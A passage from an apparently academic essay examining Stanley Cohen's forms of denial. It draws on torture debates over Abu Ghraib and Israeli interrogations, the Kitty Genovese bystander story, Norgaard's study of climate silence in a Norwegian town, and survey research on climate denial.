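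Del Rosso argues that statistics of this kind made abuse elsewhere harder to see. A table of cases did not show what guards had done to particular men, as the photographs had. By then witnesses and senators who defended the military were also speaking more carefully, of abuses "of this sort" or "like those in the prison". They may well have been right that such abuses were isolated, since few guards anywhere stage and photograph such scenes. But any event is isolated if the category is narrow enough, so anyone who counts cases has to define beforehand what will count as another one.

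Calling an incident isolated usually also assigns the blame for it. Del Rosso (2022), in *Denial*, recalls the phrase "a few bad apples", which presented Abu Ghraib as the work of a handful of soldiers who had damaged the army's reputation, rather than of the army itself. Organizations can also divide responsibility so that nobody needs such a phrase. In the Israeli system that Cohen and Golan described, the security service questioned the suspect, and then a policeman recorded the confession and presented it in court. If asked about the interrogation, the policeman could truthfully say he knew nothing about it.

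### When a new name is honest

Cohen grants that people can ask in good faith whether something "is really torture", so renaming alone does not prove denial. Suppose a man insists that his father is a social drinker, not an alcoholic. His sister could ask whether he would say the same of a neighbour who drank as much, and whether he defined alcoholism that way before anyone complained. She could also ask for a prediction they can test, such as whether his father could easily go a month without a drink.

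It is hard to check whether people apply a label evenly to their own side and to others, because a fair comparison needs similar acts. Del Rosso found that the word "torture" came up once in the American presidential debates of 2004, when President Bush used it about Saddam Hussein. This alone doesn't show a double standard, since Hussein's men did many things that nobody accused Americans of doing. The Israeli case allows a closer comparison because the act is the same. In 1999 the state did not claim that an ordinary policeman could shake an ordinary suspect, but if shaking was only moderate pressure, it is unclear why a burglar should have been spared it. The state answered that terrorists are more dangerous. That danger is relevant to whether the shaking is justified, but not to how violent it is.

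The date of a label is weaker evidence of bad faith. Landau's label came after sixteen years of concealment and, as *The Landau Commission Report* (2016), a legal commentary, points out, it applied "backward to the past" as well as to future interrogations. That is suspicious, but courts also normally classify acts only after somebody has complained. An early label may be made in bad faith too, as a precaution. Bybee signed his memoranda before the public had heard of the CIA's methods, and the Nazis had their language rules while the killing was going on. A change in a speaker's existing definition once it begins to apply to him is better evidence of bad faith.

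The most useful way to test a label is to check what it leads people to expect, which is roughly what the Israeli judges did in 1999. Someone who hears "moderate" will expect few serious injuries. Yet an expert told the court that shaking could damage the brain and spinal cord, and the state admitted that one man had died of it, through what it called an extremely rare complication. A single death might be a rare complication, but what detainees told Cohen and Golan is harder to reconcile with "moderate". B'Tselem (1992) noted that interrogators usually combined their methods, for example by keeping a man tied up in a confined space for long periods with a sack over his head and beating him at intervals. Landau had also defended pressure with the example of a captured terrorist who knows where a bomb is about to explode. Cohen and Golan replied that there was no known case of this in Israel's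 history, and that by the commission's own figures nearly half of all interrogations ended without charges or any other step against the detainee.

The American definition fails in a different way. The Justice Department withdrew Bybee's memorandum in 2004 after it leaked, and its replacement, signed by Daniel Levin that December, dropped the organ-failure standard. But Levin wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would stand. Either the approved techniques fell well short of torture under both definitions, or the conclusions had never depended on the definition. The second seems more likely, because the approved techniques included waterboarding.

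Sometimes both sides accept the same facts. When the Palestinian detainee Mustafa Akawi died in February 1992, interrogators freely admitted that they had left him handcuffed and hooded in a bitterly cold corridor for hours and had beaten him at least once. Human Rights Watch observed that the authorities and their critics disagreed less about these acts than about whether they were torture. Lawyers routinely argue in good faith about which rule applies to agreed facts, as when they dispute whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. But someone whose definition of torture narrowly excludes what his own side did should give a reason for that definition.

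### Whether there is one correct meaning

One objection to this category is that calling a reinterpretation a denial assumes that the event has a correct meaning and that the speaker is avoiding it. Del Rosso ends his preface by urging readers to call denial "by its true name", which assumes that it has one. Cohen's own definition is more cautious, since the denier gives the facts a different meaning "from what seems apparent to others". But then whether a reinterpretation counts as denial depends on who those others are. Landau, for example, thought that B'Tselem had misdescribed the interrogations.

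Cohen rejected the idea that every account is just one story among many. In a passage that Hamm quotes, he argued that if morality has no foundation, nobody can defend universal values such as those in human rights declarations. He also refused to treat Holocaust denial as a point of view that deserves equal time in a school debate, calling it "simply a fanatic rejection of evidence".

This is a good answer to somebody who denies the gas chambers, but a weaker one to Landau's defenders, who could accept all the evidence about the cold corridor and still call the treatment "moderate". Relativism would be bad for human rights, but that doesn't show it is false.

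A more modest reply is that an accuser doesn't need a definition that binds everyone if the speaker has already accepted one. This fits Cohen and Golan's choice of the UN definition over their own sense of the word. Israel had signed the Convention a year before Landau reported, and the United States wrote its own version into criminal law in 1994. "Severe" is vague, so some cases will be borderline, but others can still be clear. A government that has promised not to do something can't escape the promise by renaming the act. If the speaker has accepted no definition, and no law or settled usage supplies one, the charge of interpretive denial may be little more than a complaint that he and his accuser use a word differently.

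## Implicatory denial: accepting the facts and not what follows from them

A person in implicatory denial accepts the facts and their usual meaning but disputes what follows from them. Somebody can agree that interrogators tied a man to a low chair for days, agree that this was torture, and then give it no more thought. Cohen's examples include famine in Somalia, mass rape in Bosnia and a massacre in East Timor. A newspaper reader could fully believe the reports of these events without being disturbed or feeling any obligation to act.

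At one extreme, people hardly bother with an excuse and say things like "Not my problem", "I've got better things to think about" or "So what?" Listeners may find such remarks so out of place that they explain them away, saying that the speaker can't have understood, cares deep down or must be a psychopath. At the other extreme, people tell elaborate stories about how a decent person can know of such things and do nothing. These stories have to be believable, and Cohen thought that people told them with "mystifying degrees of sincerity".

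Cohen names four places where a response to bad news can fail:

- Cognition: the person doesn't acknowledge the facts.
- Emotion: the person isn't disturbed by them.
- Morality: the person doesn't recognize that something is wrong, or that he has any responsibility for it.
- Action: the person takes no steps.

The list covers denial in general. Failing to acknowledge the facts is mostly literal denial, so implicatory denial has more to do with emotion, morality and action. A person can respond in one of these ways without the others. One man may weep at a report on a famine and send nothing, while his neighbour feels very little but gives every month by standing order. A charity such as Oxfam would prefer the neighbour's response, and Cohen agrees that action is the issue in public appeals.

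### From knowing to acting

Cohen doesn't spell out how the implications follow from the facts. That children are starving does not by itself tell anybody to do anything, so the argument needs further premises. Suppose that a woman reads an appeal from Oxfam over breakfast:

1. It is so: children in Somalia are starving.
2. It is bad.
3. Something would help: a donation from her would feed some of them.
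4. The cost is bearable: she can spare the money.
5. The duty falls on her: she is one of the people who ought to help.

If all five premises are true, she ought to donate. Evidence can show whether the children are starving and whether donations reach them. Whether she owes them anything is a moral question, and how much she can be expected to spare is partly a moral question too. Most common excuses reject one of the premises, and any of these excuses could be correct.

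| What people say | Premise they reject | When they would be right |
|---|---|---|
| "They made it up to raise money" | It is so | There is no famine |
| "What's the big fuss about?" | It is bad | The harm is slight |
| "What can an ordinary person do?" | Something would help | Nothing open to the speaker would change anything |
| "Why should I take a risk of being victimized myself?" | The cost is bearable | The danger is large compared with the good that helping would do |
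| "It's got nothing to do with me" | The duty falls on me | The job belongs to somebody else, who can do it |
| "Someone else will deal with it" | The duty falls on me, or something would help | Someone else really is dealing with it |

Literal denial is rejecting the first premise. Interpretive denial often weakens the second, since "moderate physical pressure" sounds less bad than torture. Implicatory denial is then mainly a dispute over whether anything would help, what would have to be given up, and whose job it is.

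Two common remarks don't dispute any premise of the argument for helping. "It's worse elsewhere" may be true, but it is a reason not to help here only if the speaker is helping elsewhere. "It doesn't bother me" describes only the speaker's feelings, and any duty the speaker has to help doesn't depend on them.

Cohen's example of a justified excuse is that you can do nothing about death squads in Colombia. Even this is debatable, because Amnesty International asks people to sign petitions on the assumption that outsiders can affect killings abroad. Ordinary people usually know much less about what would help than about the suffering, so "there's nothing I can do" is easy to say and often hard to refute.

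### Three people who throw away the same letter

A nurse, an accountant and a student each receive the Oxfam letter and throw it away. The nurse already gives all she can afford to a clinic in Malawi, so she reasonably rejects the premise about cost. The accountant says that aid money ends up with warlords. Some of it may, but he has never checked, and he gives freely to a donkey sanctuary whose accounts he has never read. The student agrees with the letter and puts it on the fridge, intending to act, but throws it away a month later.

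Oxfam's records would look the same for all three. Cohen himself warns that people who care intensely may seem indifferent because they are silent. To tell the nurse from the accountant, an observer has to ask whether each of them applies their reason consistently and what they would do if it no longer held. If someone showed the accountant a charity with excellent audits, would he give to it, or would he now say that charity begins at home? A quick change of reason suggests that the first one was not what stopped him, but doesn't prove it, because a person can have several good reasons for the same decision.

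The student rejects nothing. Philosophers call her failing weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Some have doubted that it exists. An epigraph to Cohen's book, from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yang-ming, reads "To know and not to act is not to know." On that view, the student hasn't fully accepted the letter. But a smoker whose father died of lung cancer knows what cigarettes do, and he may still smoke. The difference between the student and the accountant matters in practice, because better evidence about aid might move the accountant, if anything would, whereas the student would probably have given if somebody had come to her door with a form.

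Cohen calls an excuse a rationalization only if you know what can and should be done, have the means to do it, and face no risk. Taken literally, this is too strict. A man who hears screams but doesn't ring the police because he might have to give evidence and miss a day's work is surely rationalizing, even though calling carries some risk for him. It would be better to require only that any risk be small compared with what is at stake.

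### The neighbours of Kitty Genovese

Cohen's opening examples include one of the best-known stories about bystanders, which shows how badly an outsider can misread inaction. In his account, a man attacked Kitty Genovese in a New York street over forty minutes in 1964, at least 38 neighbours saw her or heard the struggle, and nobody intervened or even telephoned the police. If that were accurate, at least 38 people would have known what was happening and left it to somebody else.

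Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked the story of the 38 witnesses against the trial transcript, other legal documents and the research of a local lawyer, Joseph De May. The number comes from a front-page New York Times article published two weeks after the murder, and no list of the 38 has ever appeared. Five people from the overlooking flats testified at the trial, and three of them had seen Genovese with her attacker, Winston Moseley. Irene Frost saw two people "standing close together, not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Andre Picq saw a man bending over a woman and beating her. Robert Mozer saw them both kneeling and shouted loudly enough to frighten Moseley away. None of the three reported seeing the stabbing.

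Genovese then got up and walked slowly round the corner, out of their sight. Moseley found her again in a stairwell at the back of the building, where only one known witness, Carl Ross, could have seen the second attack. Ross telephoned a neighbour, Sophie Farrar, who rang the police and hurried to Genovese's side. She was still alive when the police arrived. A former police officer, who was fifteen at the time, has sworn that his father called the police after the first attack, and other residents have also claimed that there were calls. Manning and colleagues treat these late recollections with caution.

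Not all the neighbours behaved well. Charles Skoller, then assistant district attorney, believed that many people had heard the screams, perhaps more than 38, and said that the prosecution kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury. But most of the neighbours didn't know that a murder was taking place. Frost didn't know that she was looking at one, so she wasn't deciding that it was somebody else's business. Mozer acted, and when he saw the man run and the woman walk away, he had some reason to think it had worked.

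The story inspired the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley to stage emergencies in which they varied how many other people a participant believed to be present. They found that people are more likely to help when alone than in company, which is now known as the bystander effect. One explanation is that responsibility spreads across the group, so that each member feels less of it and thinks "someone else will deal with it". Manning and colleagues say the effect is robust and doesn't depend on what happened in 1964. Latané agrees, and Macmillan Learning (2014) reports his reply that the precise number of witnesses is a truth with a small "t". This is a fair defence of the experiments, but it doesn't make the story an example of denial, which would require neighbours who understood what was going on.

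Victims can usually get help even if the bystander effect is real. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, studied security camera footage of public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander did something to help in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did. *The Helpful Bystander* (Discover Society, 2019) points out that the cameras recorded some fights that police files omit because bystanders ended them before the police heard of them.

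The two findings are compatible because the experiments measure how likely each person is to help, while the camera footage shows whether the victim gets help from anyone. Suppose that a lone bystander helps half the time, while each member of a group of ten helps only one time in five. If the ten decide independently, the chance that nobody helps is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The victim therefore gets help 89 per cent of the time instead of 50, even though each person in the group is less likely to help. The comparison does not extend to a famine or a warming climate, because stopping either takes more than the three or four helpers who can stop a fight.

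### A warm winter in Bygdaby

Cohen also wanted to understand how people live for years with something they know to be wrong. In *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), the American sociologist Kari Norgaard describes how a Norwegian community, which she calls by the pseudonym Bygdaby, did this with global warming.

She chose Norway because inaction there has fewer innocent explanations. Americans who did nothing about climate change might not know the facts, might think the science unsettled, or might lack time, money or interest in politics. Norwegians were rich and well educated, voted and joined parties, and tied with the Japanese for the highest newspaper readership in the world. She reasoned that if people anywhere could respond to climate change, Norwegians could.

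From June 2000 to May 2001, Norgaard lived in Bygdaby, a town of roughly 14,000 people. (Hulme's later *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* gives ten months and about 12,000 people.) She went to meetings, read the newspapers and watched the regional television news, noting what people talked about and what they left out. She also interviewed 21 women and 25 men, from teenagers to people over sixty, including farmers, students, shopkeepers and supporters of six of the nine local parties. The interviews lasted an hour or two and were nearly all in Norwegian. She began by asking about life in the town and the biggest challenges facing the town, the country and the world. Often nobody brought up global warming, so she would ask about the weather and go on from there.

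They had plenty of unusual weather to discuss. October was 4 degrees Celsius warmer than the thirty-year average, November was 5 degrees warmer, and the snow came two months late. The ski resort's owner spent 17 million kroner on equipment, and crews worked around the clock for two weeks. It opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow between bare slopes. About three dozen employees started their winter jobs late, and taxi drivers and hotels lost business. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked out on it fell through and drowned.

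The warm winter mattered to Norgaard's study because residents themselves connected it to climate change, though she doesn't claim that one winter proves anything about the climate. The three largest national newspapers ran 34 stories on climate change between November and January, and people in Bygdaby shook their heads over the weather and mentioned it in passing. One man told her that he wasn't concerned and a couple of people had doubts, but nobody she met dismissed the issue as insignificant. Yet she found no discussion of it in the local newspaper or at the strategy meetings she attended, including those of environmental groups. Hulme adds that residents did not write to the editor, press their politicians or burn less fuel.

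Her companion article, *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, describes the feelings the subject raised. People feared for the continuity of ordinary life, felt helpless and guilty, and felt that their picture of themselves and their country was under threat. Vigdis, a student active in antiracism work, said she often got afraid, depending on how much she thought about it. Eirik, who worked for the county, had a guilty conscience about driving and flying, but he wanted his wife and children to have the holidays their friends had. Liv, in her late sixties, thought people must take it as it comes.

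The rules of conversation made these feelings hard to share. People could mention climate change in small talk about the weather, but going further meant showing fear or confusion, and they were expected to show optimism, self-control and a certain coolness. They also paid more attention to the past and the neighbourhood than to the future and the rest of the world. The town was full of monuments, traditional dress and old dialect, and residents joked that they had eyes on the backs of their heads. These habits left little room for concerns such as melting ice caps or the winters of 2050, although nobody had adopted them to avoid thinking about climate change.

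When the subject did come up, people could turn to stock stories that Norway was "a little land", that it had been poor until recently, and that the Americans were far worse. National newspapers repeated that the United States had 4 per cent of the world's population but produced 25 per cent of global greenhouse gases. Norgaard points out that comparing totals makes a small country look better, and that the gap in emissions per person was much smaller.

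She links all this to oil. Norway had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years, and its standard of living depended on the income. It had promised under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to keep its emissions within 1 per cent of their 1990 level, but by 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 20 per cent. Over roughly the same period, the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40 per cent to under 10. The government and the oil industry argued that new gas-fired power stations would help the climate because gas is cleaner than coal, and that more Norwegian oil would help because producing it emitted less than producing oil elsewhere.

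Norgaard calls such arguments "claims to virtue", a phrase that the psychiatrist Robert Lifton coined for Nazi doctors who described their killing as compassion. Using that label prejudges whether the argument is true. The argument was convenient for Norway, but it may have been partly right. Whether Norwegian gas lowers the world's emissions depends on how much of it replaces coal and how much adds to the total fuel burned, which economists can study.

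Norgaard calls the whole pattern socially organized denial. People respond to their social circumstances by ignoring information together, through which subjects they discuss and which they drop. She takes this idea from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who holds that a society teaches its members what to ignore, much as it teaches them manners. No one in Bygdaby had to suppress a thought alone, because the next conversation would be about something else. *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing* describes the result as a "double reality", in which everyday life is kept separate from the forecasts. Kjersti, a teacher at the agricultural school, told Norgaard, "We live in one way, and we think in another."

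Norgaard concedes that she can't prove that denial explains the inaction. She picked people partly because they were articulate and got on with her, and she had no second town for comparison. People may instead have done nothing because they thought acting was futile. Marit, a mother in her late thirties, thought that many people told themselves they couldn't do anything about climate change, and for one household in Bygdaby this was very nearly true. The silence at the meetings is better evidence of denial, since parties and environmental groups exist to do what their members can't do alone. The oil income is weaker evidence because, although it gives Norwegians a motive for looking away, Norgaard says that the public response was meagre in all Western nations, including many with no oil to sell.

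### Whether all inaction becomes denial

Cohen admits that his term "stretches words" to cover everything from not caring to caring in silence. *Implicatory denial* (Norgaard, 2017) stretches it further, defining it for climate change as a failure to integrate what one knows into everyday life or transform it into social action. By that standard, nearly everyone is in denial about nearly everything, because there are more bad things in the world than anyone can act on. The nurse who gives her money to the clinic, the accountant and the student have all failed to turn their knowledge of the Somali famine into action, so the term fits all three and can't explain what any of them did.

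The term can also draw attention to psychology when the obstacle lies elsewhere. According to Utne Reader's *At What Levels Is Denial Really Holding Us Back?*, many social scientists prefer to explain inaction without denial. Political scientists say that little happens internationally because countries compete. If countries acted for the common good, they would quickly agree on a global price for carbon, but poorer countries want to grow and richer ones want secure energy. A government can accept everything that climate scientists say and still doubt that cutting emissions on its own would help. It may be right, but that doubt is no reason to avoid negotiating an agreement.

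One reply is to reserve the term for cases where a person could act and accepts the duty to act. This is close to Cohen's own condition for rationalization, and it excludes the nurse, but it also excludes people he meant to include. Someone who says "not my problem" about a distant famine, and sincerely believes that he owes nothing to strangers, disagrees with Cohen about ethics. He may be badly wrong, but he isn't evading a duty that he recognizes. The student does accept the duty on this particular occasion and fails to carry it out, so she isn't denying anything.

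The accountant believes that people who can easily help should do so, and he would think less of a colleague who didn't. But he exempts himself this time for a reason he would not accept from the colleague. Delinquents in Sykes and Matza's theory do much the same, using excuses to suspend rules they otherwise believe in. The reply therefore works only if "accepts the duty" means accepting the general rule, whatever the person says about the case at hand.

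Used this way, the term fits only part of what Norgaard found. Liv may have been mistaken about what people could do, but that alone isn't denial. Eirik acknowledged that he could do more and said what he would have to give up, which makes him more like the student. The story about the little land is the best candidate for implicatory denial. Norgaard told Hulme that Norwegians were proud of their country's leadership on global environmental issues. People who think a small country can influence the world by good example can't consistently deny that it can also do so by bad example.

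## Whether the three forms are really separate

Taken as statements about the same event, Cohen's three forms of denial contradict one another. Someone who argues that hooding a prisoner isn't torture (interpretive denial) accepts that the prisoner was hooded, which a literal denier would dispute. Someone who says that outsiders can do nothing about torture (implicatory denial) accepts that it is torture. Yet people combine the forms, or give one up and move on to the next. The forms may therefore be three ways of reaching the same conclusion, that the speaker needn't do anything.

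People can combine forms of denial without contradicting themselves. A man whose sister worries about their father's drinking may say, "He hardly drinks, and even if he did, he's a grown man." The second half is conditional, so it doesn't take back the first. Lawyers often argue this way, so using two forms of denial together is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

### At once and in sequence

Cohen thought that perpetrators of atrocities need literal denial and justification at the same time. Hamm recounts Cohen's argument that the Nazis denied the Holocaust while they were carrying it out. They had an ideology that justified the killing, but before the trains left for Auschwitz they began planning how to deny it, with instructions on what to lie about.

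The military junta that ruled Argentina in the late 1970s publicly denied its secret campaign of terror while also presenting its "Dirty War" as a defence of Western and Christian civilization. The two claims didn't strictly conflict, because a government can justify a war in general terms while denying particular crimes. The junta's coded language, full of references to purity and sacred duty, probably helped it make both claims. A listener could gather that something terrible was happening to the regime's opponents and that they deserved it, although no official had admitted anything.

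Governments also use the forms in sequence. In Cohen's account, a government first replies that such things don't happen here, then that what happened is really something else, and finally that it was justified anyway. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) gives two examples of governments abandoning their first denial. When the Iranian military shot down a civilian airliner in January 2020, officials at first blamed a mechanical fault. As journalists and intelligence agencies contradicted them, they admitted "human error" but attributed it to a crisis they said the United States had caused. In October 2018 the Saudi government denied any involvement in the disappearance of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and changed its account soon after the UN human rights office called for an independent inquiry.

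The three forms of denial don't follow a fixed order. Israel's Justice Ministry returned to an earlier form when it denied that the Landau commission had condoned "moderate physical pressure", and B'Tselem's report on torture drew all three forms from different people at about the same time.

Moving from one form of denial to the next doesn't prove bad faith, because honest people also change their accounts when the evidence goes against them. An Iranian spokesman who sincerely believed in the mechanical fault should have changed his account when he learned of the missile. Such a change is more suspicious if the speaker knew the first account was false, or if his conclusion stays the same however much he concedes.

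### How official denials work on an audience

If the three forms were only different wordings of one defence, they should affect listeners in much the same way. Morse and Pratt tested something close to this in September 2024 with about 2,800 American adults. Participants imagined future news reports that an unnamed country might have invaded its neighbour, causing hundreds of casualties. They also read about a government that had reportedly imprisoned hundreds of its opponents without charge.

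Some participants read that the accused government had declined to comment. The rest read one of three replies, which in the invasion story were:

- a denial: the government was not involved, and separatists had carried out the attack;
- a challenge to the law: the government had attacked, but the rules against using force were obsolete;
- a plea of special circumstances: the government had attacked, but only to defend itself against countries that harbour terrorists.

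Some participants read a reply and then a rebuttal from a UN expert body. Everyone rated how certain they were that the government was responsible, how bad its behaviour was, and how much they supported punishments such as economic sanctions.

Compared with no comment, denials lowered people's certainty that the government was responsible by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale but had no significant effect on outrage. Pleas of special circumstances lowered outrage but not certainty. Both made people less willing to punish, by 0.16 for denials (about a fifth of a standard deviation) and 0.28 for special circumstances. Calling the law obsolete had no clear effect on punishment but made people more certain that the government was responsible, as expected of a response that admits the violation.

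The UN's rebuttal cancelled the whole effect of a denial, but only about 0.1 of the 0.28 effect of a plea of special circumstances. The pattern was similar among 285 government officials, mostly American, whom Morse and Pratt recruited through LinkedIn. Only 2 per cent of those they contacted took part, so the officials may be unusual. Those from richer countries seemed swayed by special circumstances and those from poorer countries by denials, but the sample was too small to be confident of the difference.

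These results are good evidence that disputing the facts and disputing what follows from them affect different beliefs. They provide less evidence about interpretive denial. The plea of self-defence reinterprets the attack and also implies that nobody should punish it, so it combines Cohen's second and third forms. Morse and Pratt's category of denials is also wider than literal denial, because it includes the claim that Abu Ghraib was the work of "a few bad apples", which is interpretive in Cohen's terms.

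The two UN rebuttals also differed in strength. The UN experts cited physical evidence and eyewitness testimony to rebut the denial of the invasion. In response to the plea of self-defence, they said that worries about terrorism did not justify the attack, but they didn't dispute that the neighbour harboured terrorists. Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or that people change their minds more easily about facts. A third possible explanation is that the second rebuttal left the government's main factual claim unchallenged.

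### What newspaper readers wrote about the climate

The American participants were judging other people's excuses, whereas Woods, Coen and Fernández (2018), in *Moral (dis)engagement with anthropogenic climate change in online comments on newspaper articles*, looked at the reasons people give on their own behalf. They took the first hundred comments, excluding replies, on each of three articles published in March 2014 in British newspapers: the Guardian, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph. The articles reported leaks from a forthcoming UN assessment of the effects of climate change.

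They sorted the comments using the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, in which people switch off the standards they would normally apply to a harmful act. People can do this by redescribing the act, playing down their own part in it, disputing the harm or degrading the victims. The study doesn't use Cohen's forms, but most of its categories have a rough equivalent among them.

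| What the comment did | Number of comments | Nearest of Cohen's forms |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected human-caused climate change | 174 | Literal |
| Said that its effects would be good | 9 | Interpretive |
| Pointed to a more serious problem | 11 | Implicatory |
| Played down the writer's or the country's part | 11 | Implicatory |
| Said that acting on it would do harm | 4 | Implicatory |
| Said that nobody cared, or something similar | 10 | Implicatory |

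Literal denial is the most common form, partly because of the articles chosen. Two of the newspapers were right-wing, and a story about a scientific report encourages readers to argue about the science. Of the hundred Guardian comments, 24 rejected human-caused climate change, compared with 73 in the Mail and 77 in the Telegraph.

The counts also give some idea of how often people combine the forms. They add up to 219, while 191 comments contained disengagement of some kind, so at most 28 of those comments used more than one of the strategies in the table. One Telegraph reader dismissed global warming as rubbish and then complained that Britain was expected to lead the way while producing less than 1 per cent of the world's emissions. Most commenters raised only one objection, perhaps because they had no other or saw no need to add one. Someone who thinks there is no problem has little reason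 to discuss who should solve it.

In 77 comments, readers accused scientists, politicians or campaigners of lying, usually for money or to justify new taxes. Bandura would count this as disengagement. Woods and colleagues disagree, because people who are angry about being deceived are taking honesty seriously, even if they are wrong about who is deceiving them. They make a similar point about the readers who named a more serious problem, and suggest that "prioritisation" may be a better word. Cohen's scheme has the same difficulty, because these accusations aren't claims about the climate and can support any of the three forms.

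### Measuring denial with questionnaires

A questionnaire can show whether people who endorse one form also endorse the others. Wullenkord and Reese (2021) developed a scale for this purpose in *Avoidance, rationalization, and denial*, measuring what they call self-protection against the threat of climate change. Wullenkord's dissertation, *Psychological Self-Protection in the Face of Climate Change* (2021), includes an earlier version of the article with detailed results.

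Wullenkord and Reese began with 99 statements and gave them to 354 Germans, most of them young women. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that the same people tend to accept or reject together, and kept 26 statements in five groups:

- Denial of global severity: the effects on the world will be milder than predicted.
- Denial of personal severity: "Climate change will not affect me here in Germany."
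- Rationalization: "My personal influence on climate change is negligible."
- Avoidance: "I try not to think about climate change."
- Denial of guilt: "I don't need to make climate change a matter of conscience."

They classed the two kinds of severity as interpretive denial and the other three as implicatory. They left out literal denial, which they considered rare in Germany. However, one of their statements about global severity, that people overstate the human influence on the climate, comes close to literal denial.

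In this first sample, the five groups did not clearly divide into Cohen's three forms. Rationalization correlated more strongly with the two supposedly interpretive groups (0.54 and 0.51) than with avoidance (0.36) or denial of guilt (0.35). A second sample of 453 Germans showed the same pattern. In both samples, avoidance and denial of guilt were almost unrelated, though they should belong to the same form.

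Wullenkord and Reese nevertheless concluded from the second sample that the answers fitted Cohen's framework. Their model placed the five groups under two broader factors, interpretive and implicatory denial, and fitted the data well after some adjustments. But a model without these factors fitted very slightly better, and avoidance was only weakly related to the implicatory factor. The two factors were also closely correlated, apparently at 0.77. Wullenkord and Reese preferred the version with Cohen's categories because the difference in fit was tiny and that version matched the theory. This choice is reasonable, but it isn't independent support for the theory.

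Wullenkord (2022), in *From denial of facts to rationalization and avoidance*, added literal denial and surveyed 1,007 Germans, selected to match population quotas. People who scored high on one form of denial tended to score high on the rest. The answers did not fall into the distinct profiles we would expect if literal and implicatory deniers were different kinds of people. People with right-wing convictions scored higher on every form, but the link was strongest for literal and interpretive denial.

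This pattern is weaker evidence for a single defence than it first appears, because logic alone would produce some of it. Someone who thinks the climate isn't changing will also agree that Germany is safe and that he has nothing to feel guilty about. He gets a high score for implicatory denial, although he isn't in it in Cohen's sense because he doesn't accept the facts. To find out whether the forms share a motive, researchers would have to separate people who reject the implications because they reject the facts from those who accept the facts but still reject the implications.

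The links with behaviour have a similar problem. In the two samples, overall scores correlated at −0.42 and −0.36 with how environmentally friendly people said their behaviour was. For four of the five groups, the correlations were between −0.24 and −0.38, but for denial of guilt they were close to zero (−0.08 and −0.03). Wullenkord and Reese suggest that some people may deny guilt because they already do all they can, in which case they are right. The statement that one person's influence on the climate is negligible is arguably right too, at least about that person's own emissions. The scale doesn't distinguish a defensive answer from an accurate one.

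Avoidance looks like the most distinct of the five. In Wullenkord's dissertation, people who scored higher on the other kinds of denial were generally less anxious about climate change, while people who avoided the subject were more anxious. *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, which presents another questionnaire, likewise groups worrying about future generations with trying not to think about the problem. People who avoid the subject seem to have accepted the facts and found them hard to bear. They have more in common with the frightened Norwegians Norgaard describes than with someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

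The number of forms that researchers find also depends on what they ask. *The climate change skepticism questionnaire*, tested on samples of 534, 352 and 252 people, has four dimensions: doubts about the trend, its cause, its impact and the response to it. Cohen would call both of the first two literal denial. The other questionnaire has at least nine factors, one of which is making jokes. Factor analysis only groups the statements researchers have written, so it can't establish that there are exactly three or five forms of denial.

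### Excuses as something people do in conversation

The psychotherapist and researcher Bruna Seu treats denial as something people do with language rather than as a trait. For *'Shoot the messenger'* (Seu, 2011), she ran focus groups and analysed how participants justified doing nothing about human rights abuses. Following Cohen, she looked for excuses that people could draw from their culture, much as Sykes and Matza's delinquents learned theirs from one another.

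In her work on reactions to Amnesty International's appeals, Seu describes three targets of criticism: the message, the campaigners and the action they recommend. These targets don't correspond one-to-one with Cohen's forms. A person who calls an appeal manipulative may still believe everything it says, and someone who distrusts Amnesty might doubt the facts, the use of the word "torture" or what happens to the donations. Criticism of the recommended action is closest to implicatory denial, since the critic can accept everything else in the appeal.

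Another of her papers, *'In countries like that. . .' moral boundaries and implicatory denial* (Seu, 2012), examines a phrase that people use to make sense of atrocities abroad. Seu's title places the phrase under implicatory denial, and it can work that way by suggesting that outsiders have no hope of stopping a massacre. But it could equally be interpretive, because it can also make the massacre sound like a local custom rather than a crime. Speakers may not have decided which meaning they intend, and in ordinary conversation nobody will ask them to clarify.

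Focus groups can't show how common such remarks are, and what people say in front of strangers may have had nothing to do with why they threw the appeal away. But the groups do show that one person can make claims of several forms within a minute, which is why it is a mistake to use the forms to sort people rather than claims.

### What each form calls for in reply

Even if all three forms sometimes serve one purpose, they need different answers. Someone who already believes that a massacre took place but thinks a petition won't help needs to hear about a petition that worked, or about something better to do, rather than evidence of the massacre. Someone who disputes the word "torture" needs a definition they accept and an explanation of how the case meets it.

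Information may work on implicatory denial as well as literal denial, since some of the premises that people reject in implicatory denial are also factual. Evidence could show whether petitions work, or whether the neighbouring country in Morse and Pratt's story harboured terrorists. It won't persuade someone who thinks he owes strangers nothing, though a moral argument might.

Whether information persuades people also depends on who provides it. Woods and colleagues doubt that factual arguments will persuade readers who think climate scientists are lying, unless their distrust is dealt with first. In Morse and Pratt's study, however, telling some participants that critics had accused the UN of bias made no significant difference to the effect of its rebuttals. But one sentence about the UN is a weak test, and the Telegraph's readers had probably held their opinion of climate scientists for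 years. For people who avoid the subject because it frightens them, more alarming facts could lead to more avoidance.

Answering one objection may bring out the next, as Cohen's sequence of government replies suggests. Answering can still be worthwhile for the audience's sake, as it was when the UN rebutted the denial in Morse and Pratt's experiment. An individual may also reveal the next objection in advance, as the Telegraph reader did by complaining about Britain's share of emissions. Even if somebody convinced him that the planet was warming, he would still want to know why Britain should go first.

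## From past atrocities to threats that have not yet happened

Horwitz could ask what the neighbours of Mauthausen had known because historians had already established what happened in the camp. With a forecast, there is no event to document yet, and there may never be one. Suppose engineers warn that an old dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing in the next twenty years, and a man in the town below says that it won't fail. Even if the engineers' estimate is right, the dam will probably still be standing in twenty years, and the man will seem to have been right.

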